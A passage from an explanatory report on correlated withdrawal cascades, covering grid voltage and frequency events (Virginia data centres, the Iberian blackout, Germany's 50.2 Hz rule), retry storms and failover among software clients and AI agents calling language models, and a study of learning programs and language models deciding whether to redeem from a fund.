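The grid can also have too much voltage, and a large enough withdrawal can push it that way. On 22 July 2026 data centres in the same region took about 3,800 MW off the grid, the largest such loss that PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, has experienced. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, gives the preliminary timeline, with findings from the local utility, Dominion. A conductor pulled out of its sleeve on a 230 kV line, and automatic reconnection again repeated the fault. The first 2,970 MW left 24 seconds after the line first opened. Another 1,099 MW followed 67 seconds later. (The two waves add up to more than 3,800 MW, which is the net fall in demand.)

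According to PJM, the first wave of departures raised the voltage, which caused the second. If so, the branching ratio was about 0.37 (1,099 divided by 2,970). But switches reconnected the broken line at 07:57:25 and 07:57:30, shortly before the second wave left at 07:57:40. Some of those sites may have been reacting to two more voltage dips, which would make 0.37 an upper limit.

Either way, the chain of events was short. Capacitor banks switched off, some automatically because of the high voltage, and operators connected reactors to lower it. Frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, and the data centres were back on the grid within 30 minutes. The 2024 withdrawal was less than half as large, and NERC reported no second wave driven by high voltage, so a population that withdraws harmlessly at one size may cause harm after it has grown.

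### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. Generators in Spain had disconnected in a chain because the voltage was too high, and each disconnection raised it further. A panel of 49 experts investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, and its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as the first of this kind in Europe.

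The mechanism depends on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing work. Equipment lowers the voltage around it when it absorbs reactive power and raises the voltage when it supplies reactive power. A long line absorbs reactive power when it carries a lot of current and supplies it when it carries little, so voltage tends to rise on a lightly loaded grid.

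Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW would absorb 10 at 50 MW and none once disconnected. When high voltage makes such a plant disconnect, the grid loses that absorption, which was holding the voltage down. The lines that carried the plant's output also carry less power, which raises the voltage further. If the voltage at a neighbouring plant then exceeds that plant's own limit, it disconnects too.

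The grid was already fragile before the blackout. Power had swung back and forth between regions twice in the preceding half hour. Operators damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which left many lines lightly loaded and raised the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the final sequence of events, based on the panel's 472-page report.

| Time on 28 April | Event |
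|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW; small wind and solar units lose another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
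| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France fails |

The second large loss came 19 seconds after the first, and the third came about one second later. Operators had reactors that could have absorbed more reactive power, but about 42 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was disconnected at 12:32, and connecting a reactor required a manual decision and time to carry it out. The panel's simulations show that larger reserves of capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

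There was also very little margin between the highest voltage allowed on the grid and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Spanish rules let the 400 kV grid run at up to 435 kV, while the limit in most of Europe is 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. Some were set to disconnect below the required voltage, and some disconnected instantly when a short delay would have allowed a brief spike to pass.

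The evidence does not explain every disconnection. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* notes that the panel's first report, in October 2025, gave no reason for the two trips near Badajoz. The voltage at one of them measured 435.4 kV, but that reading may already have included the effect of the loss. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that the panel could not establish the cause of most trips in the next group. The case for a cascade therefore rests on the physics, the simulations, and measurements showing that voltage rose between the early and late disconnections. This is still far better evidence than exists for the order in which market makers withdrew in May 2010.

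As generators disconnected and frequency fell, automatic safeguards disconnected customers to match demand to supply. The safeguards worked as designed but did not help. Lower demand lightens the load on the lines, which raises voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by a US research institute for the power industry, points out that such schemes sometimes make excessive voltage worse. Their designers had planned for a shortage of power, but during a voltage cascade, disconnecting customers could speed up the loss of generators it was meant to stop.

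There is a dispute over who should have controlled the voltage. The panel found that several large conventional power stations often failed to absorb as much reactive power as the rules required, though the rules set no financial penalty for this. EPRI puts more weight on how the operator ran the grid. It counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning and says that fewer power stations able to control voltage were scheduled than on any other day of 2025. Two large generating companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, and its emphasis suits them, but the panel also concluded that there was no single cause.

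Heavy spinning generators provide inertia, which is resistance to changes in frequency. The panel's simulations showed that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of the European grid. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, also rejects the explanation, given by many commentators, that a lack of inertia was to blame.

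### The German 50.2 Hz rule

German engineers found a dangerous disconnection setting shared by many small solar plants before it caused a blackout. From the mid-2000s, connection rules required these plants to disconnect immediately if grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz. High frequency means too much generation, so the rule made sense while there were few solar plants. By about 2011, however, the plants with this setting could produce several times the 3,000 MW of fast reserve that the continental grid kept for sudden losses. On a sunny day, a modest surplus could have made them all disconnect at once, causing a severe shortage.

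New plants then had to reduce their output gradually as frequency rose above 50.2 Hz. A 2012 regulation required roughly 300,000 existing plants to be converted so that they either responded in the same gradual way or disconnected at different frequencies spread over a range. Electricity customers paid most of the cost through network charges and the renewable-energy surcharge.

Solar plants are less likely to overcorrect a surplus if they disconnect at different frequencies. An example 50 Hz grid has 1,000 solar plants of 1 MW each, and every surplus megawatt raises frequency by 0.001 Hz. Demand then falls by 250 MW, which would raise frequency to 50.25 Hz. If every plant disconnects at 50.2 Hz, the surplus becomes a shortfall of 750 MW, and frequency falls towards 49.25 Hz. If the limits are instead spread evenly from 50.2 to 51.2 Hz, one more plant disconnects for each 0.001 Hz above 50.2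 Hz. After 25 plants have disconnected, the remaining surplus of 225 MW holds frequency at 50.225 Hz, and no more plants disconnect.

The plants could also all follow the same rule if it reduced output gradually. If each cut its output by 40 per cent for every hertz above 50.2, as the later German standard required, frequency would settle near 50.236 Hz with every plant still at almost 99 per cent of its output. Much of the danger in the old rule came from making each plant switch straight from full output to none.

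Solar plants that disconnect at high frequency help bring the frequency down, but the Spanish generators that disconnected at high voltage pushed the voltage higher. When disconnections worsen the problem in this way, spreading out the generators' limits may not prevent a cascade. Suppose 1,000 generators have voltage limits spread evenly from 435 to 445 kV, or 100 per kilovolt. A disturbance raises the voltage to 435.1 kV, and ten disconnect. If each disconnection adds 8 volts, those ten add 80 volts and cause eight more to disconnect. Each disconnection therefore causes an average of 0.8 more, a figure called the branching ratio, and about 50 generators disconnect in all. If each disconnection adds 12 volts, the ratio is 1.2 and the cascade continues until all 1,000 have disconnected.

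| What one departure does | Departures with one shared limit | Departures with spread limits |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers frequency by 0.001 Hz | 1,000 | 25 |
| Raises voltage by 8 volts | 1,000 | 50 |
| Raises voltage by 12 volts | 1,000 | 1,000 |

For N generators with limits spread evenly over a range W, where each departure raises the voltage by v, the branching ratio is

b = Nv / W

It stays below 1 only if the range is wider than the voltage rise that losing all the generators would cause. In the last row of the table, that rise is 12 kV and the range is only 10 kV. Spanish generators had differing limits, but the grid could already run at 435 kV, which left little room to spread the limits above that level. Lowering some limits would only have made the first generators disconnect sooner.

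### Staying connected, and coming back in stages

Another approach is to require equipment to stay connected through voltage drops and rises of a specified size and duration, which is called a ride-through duty. After the Iberian blackout, the panel recommended that grid operators check generators' limits and time delays, and that small solar plants withstand periods of high voltage. It also recommended that generators adjust their reactive power to the voltage, which would weaken the feedback by reducing v in the formula above.

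A data centre's UPS can briefly run the computers on its batteries without switching the site to backup generators. Conference slides from NERC (2026) give an example setting in which the UPS draws on its batteries if voltage falls to between 0.15 and 0.5 per unit, then quickly returns to grid power if the dip ends within 1.5 seconds. All six dips in July 2024 were within those limits, so sites with this setting could have returned to grid power after each one, unless a separate rule that counts dips disconnected them at the third.

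In 2019 PJM approved voluntary guidelines for wind and solar plants to stay connected during grid faults, and it now has the same problem with large customers disconnecting. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, argues that data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early during faults that the grid clears correctly. The data centres' controls worked as their owners intended, which was to protect computers and cooling equipment.

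Binding US rules are still incomplete. NERC published reports and held workshops on large loads in 2025, and its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) concluded that it had to act. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has had draft ride-through requirements for large electronic loads since November 2025. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit its first mandatory standards for data centres and similar loads by the end of the year. According to Wharton, these will cover connection requirements and the data that planners need to model a site's behaviour. Minimum ride-through levels are due in 2027. Under its draft, NERC would register the owners and operators of sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above, which leaves out smaller sites even if thousands of them share a setting.

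Riding through a disturbance costs the owner money and mainly protects other people. It may require sturdier power supplies, wear batteries faster and put expensive computers at some risk. A data centre with working backup loses little by disconnecting, and Power Magazine notes that the resulting trouble on the grid does not appear as a problem in the site's own event log. Some equipment also cannot physically ride through every disturbance. Mali and Davis (2026), in *Reliability Compliance Update*, describe a draft exemption from the rules on repeated disturbances for certain generators connected through direct-current links, because the devices that absorb their surplus energy can take only a limited amount of heat. A duty to stay connected that ignored such limits could damage equipment and lead to a much longer disconnection than the one it was meant to prevent.

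Equipment that has disconnected also has to reconnect without causing a new disturbance. NERC recommends that operators' agreements with large customers limit how fast they reconnect. In the UPS example, a site running entirely on its batteries waits for one second of stable grid power, then moves its load back to the grid over ten seconds. That is gradual for one site, but if sites totalling 1,500 MW do it together, demand rises by 150 MW per second. If the operator instead reconnects them in ten equal groups a minute apart, demand rises by only 15 MW per second during each group's ramp, though the last group spends nine more minutes on its own generators.

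Generators also need to reconnect carefully. During the restoration in Spain and Portugal, operators rebuilt the grid from small separate sections, and an uncontrolled burst of solar power could make a section collapse again. The panel therefore asked for clear rules on when small solar plants may reconnect. Their owners would lose some income while they waited, and a plant that cannot receive instructions from the operator would need a built-in delay. These delays would also have to differ between plants so that they don't all reconnect at the same moment.

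## Software clients that retry or change provider together

Software clients that lose access to a service can also return at the same time, often within seconds. A client is a program that sends requests to a server and waits for answers, such as a phone app or an AI agent that calls a language model over the internet. Most clients have a timeout, a limit on how long they wait. When the timeout expires, the client sends the request again (a retry), switches to another provider or reports a failure.

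A client that gives up for good reduces the load on a busy server, but one that retries sends another request almost at once, and its abandoned request often stays in the queue too. Retrying makes sense for a single client because many faults are brief, but thousands of clients retrying after the same fault can stop the server from recovering.

### How retries keep a server down

Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 70. A fault makes every request fail for a while. Clients retry each failed request three times, so the server receives 280 requests a second. After engineers repair the fault, the server can handle only 100 of those 280, so its queue grows by 180 every second. If clients time out after 5 seconds, any request with more than 500 others ahead of it will time out before the server reaches it. The server then spends all its time on requests that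 have already timed out, so every attempt still fails and the clients keep sending 280 requests a second.

Engineers call this a metastable failure, an overload that continues after its original cause has gone because the system's own reaction sustains it. When retries are the cause, they also call it a retry storm. Like the fund with two equilibria, the server has two stable states at the same level of demand. With a short queue, every request succeeds at the first attempt and 70 arrive each second. With a long one, every attempt fails and 280 arrive. If a fraction f of attempts fail, the load is

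70 × (1 + f + f² + f³)

This passes 100 when f reaches about 0.31, so the tipping point comes when nearly a third of attempts fail. If the server normally received 25 requests a second or fewer, three retries per request could never overload it.

A retry budget limits retries to a share of first attempts. With a budget of 10 per cent, the server receives at most 77 requests a second even if all of them fail, which leaves capacity for 23 more. If the fault left 2,300 requests in the queue, new requests at first wait 23 seconds and time out, but the queue shrinks by 23 requests a second. After about 78 seconds it falls below 500, and requests begin to succeed.

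Retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. If an agent, the code library it uses and its company's gateway (a program that passes requests on to a provider) each make up to four attempts, a single request can reach the provider 64 times.

### When a server can get stuck

In the standard mathematical model of a single queue, a server can't get stuck in this way. If requests arrive more slowly than the server handles them, even a very long queue drains in a time proportional to its length. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) shows that a second stable state appears once the model includes retries. Its model tracks the length of the queue and the number of failed requests waiting to be sent again, and calculates whether each is likely to rise or fall.

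In the paper's main example, a server handles 10 requests a second on average and receives 9.5, and clients time out after 9 seconds and retry three times. A 200-second spike to 20 requests a second fills the queue, and in the simulation the queue was still full 600 seconds after the spike ended. Both numbers in the model tend to fall while the queue is short and to rise once it passes a tipping point. Different parts of the paper put that point at a queue of about 65, 75 or 100 requests. A simple estimate is 90, because a server that handles 10 requests a second clears 90 in one 9-second timeout.

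Alvaro and colleagues also prove that the queue in their model will eventually drain, because chance will bring a long enough run of few arrivals and quick answers. But the expected time to drain rises steeply with the length of the queue, so in practice somebody has to step in. In their simulation, cutting arrivals from 9.5 to 8 a second was enough. This small cut may have worked because their server turns requests away once its queue is full. The same proportional cut in the earlier example, from 70 to 59, would still leave about 236 requests arriving each second and wouldn't help. An operator who copies a throttle from another system could therefore easily choose one that is far too weak.

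*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines a metastable fault as a loop between components that would each settle down on their own. It is reasonable for a client to retry until it gets an answer and for a server to work through its queue in order, but after a large enough shock each makes the other's problem worse. In the paper's example, the server can process 35 requests per time step, 30 new ones arrive, and clients resend every four steps until they get an answer. The system recovers from a small surge, but a larger one leaves a backlog that grows without limit.

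Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that turning clients away, the usual response, treats the symptom. They prefer to have the server keep retries in a separate queue and answer first attempts before them. In the earlier example, the server can handle 100 requests a second, so it would answer all 70 first attempts in time and they would produce no new retries. This requires clients to label their retries, but an impatient client can get a faster answer by sending its retry as a new request. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also note that capping the number of retries per request does not remove the failure, which agrees with the example of three retries.

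Their definition also covers failures without overload. At a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, the program that manages a data centre's servers got into a loop in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a failure of this kind in its Northern Virginia region. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), two copies of a program that updates internet addresses interfered with each other at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. One had fallen behind and wrote an old list of addresses over a new one. The other then deleted the old list as out of date, which left no address for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Engineers restored the address at 2:25 a.m.

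By then a second problem had built up in EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical server, a short-term record it must keep renewing, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. Over two and a half hours the leases gradually ran out. Virtual machines that were already running carried on, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls the result "congestive collapse". It fits the definition of a metastable failure, because the management software's repeated attempts kept it overloaded even though DynamoDB was working again.

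AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting selected machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again. The original fault had lasted 2 hours and 37 minutes, and the overload that followed took another three hours to clear.

The backlog then reached the software that sends network settings to new virtual machines, so for several hours customers could start machines that had no working connection. Load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, use automatic health checks to remove any that seem broken. These checks tested new machines before their settings had arrived. A machine would fail one check, pass the next and fail again, so the load balancers kept removing working equipment and putting it back. The extra checks slowed the checking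 system, and automatic safeguards then took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removal, and the healthy capacity returned to service.

The load balancers' removal of capacity was a correlated withdrawal of supply. The health checks, like the price checks at trading firms in May 2010, could not confirm whether the trouble they detected was real. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed checks. It also plans to slow incoming work based on queue length and to test in advance how the lease system recovers.

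Amazon's own client programs caused the collapse. AWS doesn't report queue lengths, the number of retries, or how much customers' retries added to the load, so outsiders can't calculate a branching ratio. The order of events is still strong evidence for a feedback loop, because the overload outlasted its cause by hours and ended after engineers limited new work and emptied the queues.

### Retries sent to an overloaded language model

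Language models are slow and expensive to run, so abandoned requests to them waste more resources than most. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested how retries affect vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, on a single graphics processor. They sent requests at 60 per cent of capacity, raised the rate to 270 per cent for 107 seconds, and then returned it to 60 per cent for 12 minutes. Clients timed out after 120 seconds and retried up to three times. The researchers repeated the test with three models.

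Service returned to normal within about nine minutes of the surge when clients did not retry, but when they did, no call made in the 12 minutes after the surge got an answer. Calls that would use 60 per cent of capacity if each were attempted once use 240 per cent if each is attempted four times. The engine was still completing work at close to its full rate, but too late for any of it to be useful.

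Zhang and Wang found that cancelling a request when its client hung up helped if clients did not retry. When clients did retry, cancellation raised the share of answered calls from zero to between 13 and 38 per cent, depending on the model, but service never recovered. Their detailed records of one model suggest that retries often reached the front of the queue too late to be answered. A call that timed out went to the back of the queue as a retry and waited about 120 seconds. It typically reached the front with less than half a second left before it timed out again. The engine began to read the prompt, the client hung up, and the call went to the back again. About 80 to 85 per cent of the engine's prompt processing was for requests it later abandoned.

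Whether the engine got stuck depended on the size of the surge. After a surge to 150 per cent of capacity, the backlog would take 54 seconds to clear, well within the timeout, and all three models recovered despite retries. After a surge to 270 per cent, it would take 182 seconds, and none recovered within the 12 minutes. At 200 per cent, it would take 107 seconds, and one of the three failed to recover, though the researchers ran that test only once per model. The engine therefore seems to start getting stuck when the backlog takes about as long to clear as clients will wait.

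This also limits how far the result applies. OpenAI's standard Python library waits 600 seconds by default and restarts the count whenever new text arrives. Clients with a 600-second limit would need a backlog of about ten minutes before the same loop could start. The experiment used artificial prompts, one version of one program and a single retry rule, but it does show that the loop can occur in real model-serving software. In the traced runs with cancellation, the engine's standard counter of processed text left out a third to a half of the work on prompts, because it records a prompt only when the first word of the answer appears. An operator who used that counter to decide when to add machines would have greatly underestimated the load.

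Zhang and Wang report that Huang and colleagues collected 22 metastable failures from 11 organisations and found that retries sustained more than half of them.

### When one provider's customers move to another

Many companies let their agents switch to another model provider when the usual one fails, often through a gateway that switches automatically. This is the clearest case of correlated withdrawal among AI agents, because the same error message makes all of them switch. Their withdrawal shifts load from the failed provider to the others.

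Suppose five providers of equal size each run at 70 per cent of capacity. If one fails and its customers spread evenly over the other four, each of those runs at 87.5 per cent. If a second fails, the remaining three would each need to run at 117 per cent, so all of them would be overloaded. To survive two failures, the five would normally have to run at 60 per cent or less.

Even the move from 70 to 87.5 per cent of capacity makes the remaining providers much more fragile. With three retries per request, a provider at 70 per cent becomes overloaded when about 31 per cent of attempts fail, while one at 87.5 per cent becomes overloaded when only 12.5 per cent fail. A minor fault that customers would hardly have noticed at the lower load could now start a retry storm.

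The calculation also assumes that customers choose different replacements. If every gateway lists the same provider as its first alternative, that provider's load rises from 70 to 140 per cent of capacity while the other three stay at 70. It has room for only 43 per cent of the arriving customers. If it fails too and all its traffic moves to the next provider on a shared list, the load there reaches 210 per cent. One failure could take down all five providers in turn, even though the other four together had enough capacity for all the traffic.

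*ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a small case of clients switching provider and retrying together. The test ran 100 simultaneous conversations through a gateway that switched to another provider when the main one failed. One alternative was the free tier of Google's Gemini, which accepted 15 requests a minute. All 100 conversations moved to it at once. It accepted a few requests and refused the rest, and each refused client waited exactly 2 seconds before trying again. At that pace, 100 clients send 3,000 requests a minute, 200 times the limit. The gateway eventually ran out of network connections and crashed.

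Pandey and Singh then made clients wait longer after each failure, with a random delay added, and say that this was necessary and sufficient to solve the problem. Their evidence doesn't fully support that claim, because they also dropped Gemini from the final tests and used Anthropic's Claude as the only alternative. The change of provider may explain much of the improvement. A service that accepts 15 requests a minute needs almost seven minutes to accept 100, however the clients space them, but the final version of the test program gave up after five attempts, in under a minute.

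The overload happened by accident during development, and Pandey and Singh did not measure it systematically. *ContinuityBench* measures whether a conversation keeps its context when it moves to a new provider. The new provider recalled a fact from earlier in the conversation in 744 of 750 cases when the gateway sent the full history, and in none when it sent only the latest message. To preserve context, the gateway therefore has to send the full history, which the new provider must process, so 100 conversations arriving together can bring more work than 100 new ones.

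Pandey and Singh (2026) repeat this account with different details in *Failure Atlas*, a catalogue of ways such gateways break. In this version, the clients retry after 1 second, the provider is simulated, and a quarter of requests fail permanently. The two accounts probably come from the same series of tests and should count as one piece of evidence. Both researchers work at Metriqual, which makes a gateway, so they have a commercial interest in the problem, though the mechanism they describe is an old one.

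Similar contention can arise within one company. In April 2026, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues ran 11 coding agents at once on a single Anthropic account (*HIVEMIND*, 2026). Three crashed when their connections failed, after using about 45,000 tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) each. Their work was lost because a coding agent builds up context over dozens of calls and often can't resume after one fails. The researchers believe that starting the agents five seconds apart would have let all 11 finish, but they didn't test this.

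HiveMind is a program that sits between the agents and the provider, limits how many requests are in progress, and retries failed ones on the agents' behalf. On a simulated server with five agents, no agents failed with or without it. In the six tests with ten or more agents, 72 to 100 per cent of the agents failed without HiveMind and 0 to 18 per cent failed with it.

The comparison overstates HiveMind's advantage, because the simulated agents in the uncoordinated tests stopped at the first error they could not recover from. Real clients usually retry, and OpenAI's library does so twice by default. The researchers did not compare HiveMind with agents that each retry sensibly on their own, which would be the most useful test. The test that imitated the original incident also had only 11 agents, of which 18 per cent failed in the main results and none in a second set, a difference of two agents.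 Tests on real models running locally showed little difference, because those servers queue extra requests. One early run lost one agent in ten to a dropped connection. After the researchers added that error to the list that HiveMind retries, no agent failed with or without HiveMind. Nobody has yet shown the gain on a commercial provider's service.

None of these studies documents a real outage in which one AI provider's customers overloaded another. Two providers failing on the same day would be weak evidence of this, since both may rent machines from the same cloud company and fail together for that reason. A convincing case would need traffic records from the provider that failed second, showing a surge in new requests from the first provider's customers before the second provider's errors began. Providers have these records, and gateway companies could supply some of the data.

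### Spacing retries out and limiting them

Under exponential backoff, a client doubles its wait after each failure, for example from 1 second to 2, 4, 8 and 16. Jitter adds a random delay to each wait so that clients do not all retry together, just as data centres are reconnected in stages. Its effect depends on its size. Pandey and Singh add a random delay of up to one second, however long the wait, and HiveMind's jitter does not grow with the wait either. If 100 clients fail at once, most of them will still arrive within about two and a half seconds of one another after five such waits. If each client instead chose its fifth wait at random between 0 and 16 seconds, their arrivals would be spread over at least 16 seconds.

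Neither method limits the total number of retries. Farahbakhsh and colleagues report that exponential backoff eliminates the retry storm in their model, but in the example of the server receiving 70 requests a second it would only delay one, because new requests keep arriving regardless of what earlier clients do. If each request is eventually sent four times, the load reaches 280 requests a second whether the attempts are a second or a minute apart. The clients in Zhang and Wang's experiment waited a random 0.25 to 3 seconds before each retry, and the engine still got stuck. Backoff works better when each client in a fixed group waits for an answer before sending anything new, as an agent does in the middle of a task, because the group then sends fewer requests in total.

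A retry budget limits the total number of retries. In Zhang and Wang's tests, a budget of 10 per cent restored service on all three models by refusing most retries, so calls that had failed during the surge mostly stayed failed. A budget also works only while first attempts leave enough capacity for retries, which at 10 per cent means a normal load below about 91 per cent of capacity. If one of the five providers fails, a budget keeps the others at 96 per cent or less, but if two fail, first attempts alone exceed the remaining capacity. Each gateway can enforce a budget only on its own customers, so a provider that wants to limit all retries has to impose the limit itself.

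A client circuit breaker stops sending requests to a failing service for a while and then tests it with a few. HiveMind's breaker opens when there have been at least 20 recent requests and at least half of them have failed. It refuses all requests for 10 seconds and then lets one through. If that one succeeds, normal traffic resumes. *Failure Atlas* recommends a breaker at the gateway because it protects a failing server from useless work.

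However, a breaker is also a rule for withdrawing, and many companies may use the same settings. If a thousand gateways encounter the same fault, their breakers can all open at nearly the same time, send a thousand test requests 10 seconds later, and return to full traffic together if those succeed. A random waiting time and a gradual return would reduce this risk. If the gateways switch to another provider while their breakers are open, they also move the overload there. And if a server can still answer 40 per cent of requests, the open breakers block those too.

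### Turning work away

Admission control limits how many requests a server or gateway accepts at once and makes the others wait or try later. In the HiveMind experiments, 9 of 11 agents still failed with only this limit switched on, because it did nothing about the random connection errors in the test. When only automatic retries were switched off, 7 of 11 failed. Retries are dangerous when a whole service is down, but they can help agents recover from scattered faults, so banning them would be a poor solution.

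A limit that makes requests wait can just move the queue elsewhere. Zhang and Wang tested such a limit at the gateway, with 100 requests in progress and cancellation switched on. When the gateway served the oldest requests first, service did not recover, even when it also refused requests that it expected to miss their deadline. Service did recover when the gateway served the newest first, because those requests still had time left, while clients were about to give up on the oldest ones. People who have waited longest may find this order unfair.

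Load shedding means refusing or dropping some requests so the server can answer the rest in time. Zhang and Wang compared several methods on one of their models by counting how many calls made during the surge got a full answer within 14 minutes.

| Method, with clients retrying | Did service recover? | Surge calls answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 51–53% |
| Retry budget of 10 per cent | Yes | 51–54% |
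| Engine refuses work beyond 100 requests | Yes | 41% |
| Gateway limit of 100, newest first, with cancellation | Yes | 93–94% |
| Gateway connects each retry to work already under way | Yes | 100% |

The strict limit of 100 restored service as early as the researchers' definition of recovery allowed, but 477 calls failed in each run. Refused clients may also send their requests to another provider, so shedding load to protect one service can increase the load on another. Zhang and Wang point out that when requests take only microseconds, refusing one takes about as much work as answering it.

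In the method in the table's last row, the gateway matches a retry to the original call and, if the engine is still working on that call, connects the client to that work instead of starting again. No call was lost, though nearly half of the calls from the surge finished after the original 120-second limit. When the gateway cancelled abandoned work immediately, the retries had nothing to connect to and service did not recover. Waiting 10 seconds before cancelling fixed this because every client retried within 3 seconds. The retry must also carry the same identifier as the original call and reach the same gateway. The OpenAI library does not send an identifier unless the programmer adds one.

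Connecting retries is the better choice for an agent that needs every answer to finish its task, because a late answer is better than none. A live phone assistant, however, has little use for an answer that arrives two minutes late. Of the calls made after the surge, 99 per cent were answered within 120 seconds under a retry budget with cancellation, compared with 89 per cent under connected retries with delayed cancellation.

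Limits on requests can fail because of the outages that make them necessary. *Failure Atlas* describes a bug in LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway that limited how many requests each customer could have in progress. When a provider failed, the gateway sometimes did not subtract the failed request from its count. After enough of these errors, it refused all of a customer's requests, even though none were in progress, until somebody cleared the counter by hand.

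Connecting retries, cancelling abandoned work and spacing out requests all reduce waste, but they add no capacity. After two of the five providers fail, customers want 350 units of work and the other three can do 300, so at least 50 have to wait or go undone. HiveMind lets its users mark some tasks as more urgent, so a company can decide which of its own tasks run first. This doesn't set priorities between companies, because no gateway has access to other companies' tasks and each customer has a reason to call its own work urgent.

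## Learning algorithms and language models in a fund redemption game

People wrote the price checks, voltage limits and retry rules in advance, but some newer agents work out for themselves whether to leave. Anand and colleagues tested two types in a mutual fund game like the 100-share example, where each redemption reduces what the remaining agents gain by waiting. Some were simple programs that learn by trial and error, and the others were language models that reasoned about a written description of the fund.

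The learning programs left together even when the fund was so strong that staying was the better choice whatever the others did. The language models left weak funds and stayed with strong ones, but they made different choices about the funds in between, although they were copies of one model with the same instructions. The European Central Bank (ECB) published the latest version of the study in May 2026. A June 2025 draft used other language models, and its conclusions about their ability to coordinate were more optimistic.

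### How private signals pick one outcome

In the 100-share example, where 60 investors can leave, "all redeem" and "all stay" are both equilibria if the return r is between 1 and about 3.57. This assumes every investor knows r exactly and knows that the others know it too.

Game theorists call the version without that assumption a global game. Carlsson and van Damme showed in 1993 that a game with two equilibria can have only one when each player sees the facts with a small private error. Morris and Shin applied the idea to currency attacks in 1998, and Goldstein and Pauzner applied it to bank runs in 2005.

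Suppose each investor in the example estimates r with an independent error of up to 0.05 either way. An investor whose estimate is below 1 redeems whatever she thinks the others will do. An investor with an estimate of 1.01 would stay if she were alone, but she expects about 40 per cent of the others to have estimates below 1 and redeem. That makes waiting worth only about 0.8 to her, so she redeems as well. Investors with slightly higher estimates foresee this and redeem too. Similar reasoning applies downwards from 3.57, above which everyone stays, and the two lines of reasoning meet at a single value of r.

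To find that value, take an investor whose estimate lies exactly on the threshold. She can't tell whether hers is the lowest of the 60 estimates, the highest or somewhere in between, so the number of others who redeem is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 59. Averaged over those 60 cases, waiting pays 0.743 times r, which equals 1 when r is about 1.35. With A investors free to leave, the general formula is

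r* = A / Σ (N − n(1 + c)) / (N − n), summed over n = 0 to A − 1

A fund that returns 1.5 is now safe, because everyone's estimate is above 1.35. A fund that returns 1.3 has a run, although all its investors would do better if they stayed. Halving c, the cost of selling early, to 0.25 lowers the threshold to about 1.15. But a public estimate brings back both equilibria, because each investor then knows exactly what the others have seen.

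### The fund, the learners and the language models

The fund in the experiment has 50 investors, of whom 30 can leave, and c is 0.25. Anand and colleagues represent the fund's fundamentals with a number θ between 0 and 1 and set r to 2θ. Everyone should redeem when θ is below 0.5 and stay when it is above about 0.76. The formula gives a private-signal threshold of about 0.57.

In one version the fund earns 2θ for certain. In another, with default risk, it earns 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The draft called these an equity fund and a bond fund. The average return is the same, so the theory predicts that investors who care only about the average will make the same decisions in both. Investors either know θ or receive a private signal of it that is off by at most 0.01 or 0.05.

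The learning programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each learner has a table with 75 rows for different levels of θ and two columns, for redeeming and for staying. Each entry is a running estimate of the payoff from that choice at that level. In each round of play, called an episode, the learner observes θ and usually makes the choice with the higher entry in the matching row, but sometimes it explores by choosing at random. It then replaces the entry for the choice it made with 90 per cent of the old value plus 10 per cent of the payoff it received. The learners have no access to the payoff formula, and they treat the other investors as part of their environment.

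At the start, all choices are random. The chance of exploring at random then shrinks by 0.001 per cent per episode, to about 0.7 per cent by the end of 500,000 episodes. The researchers trained 25 separate groups of 30 learners.

The researchers used DeepSeek's R1-0528 as the language model, partly because its full written reasoning is available. They gave it the payoff formula and all the numbers, told it to maximise its return, and asked for one word, "redeem" or "stay". They made a separate call to the model for each of the 30 investors, with randomness set to zero, and ran the whole test three times.

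| Setting | Q-learners that redeem | Language models that redeem |
|---|---|---|
| θ known, no default risk | All below 0.558, none above | All below 0.5, none above about 0.76, some in between |
| θ known, default risk | Falls from all to none around 0.85 | Almost unchanged |
| Private signals within 0.01 | Sharp switch near 0.57 | Sharp switch near 0.57 |
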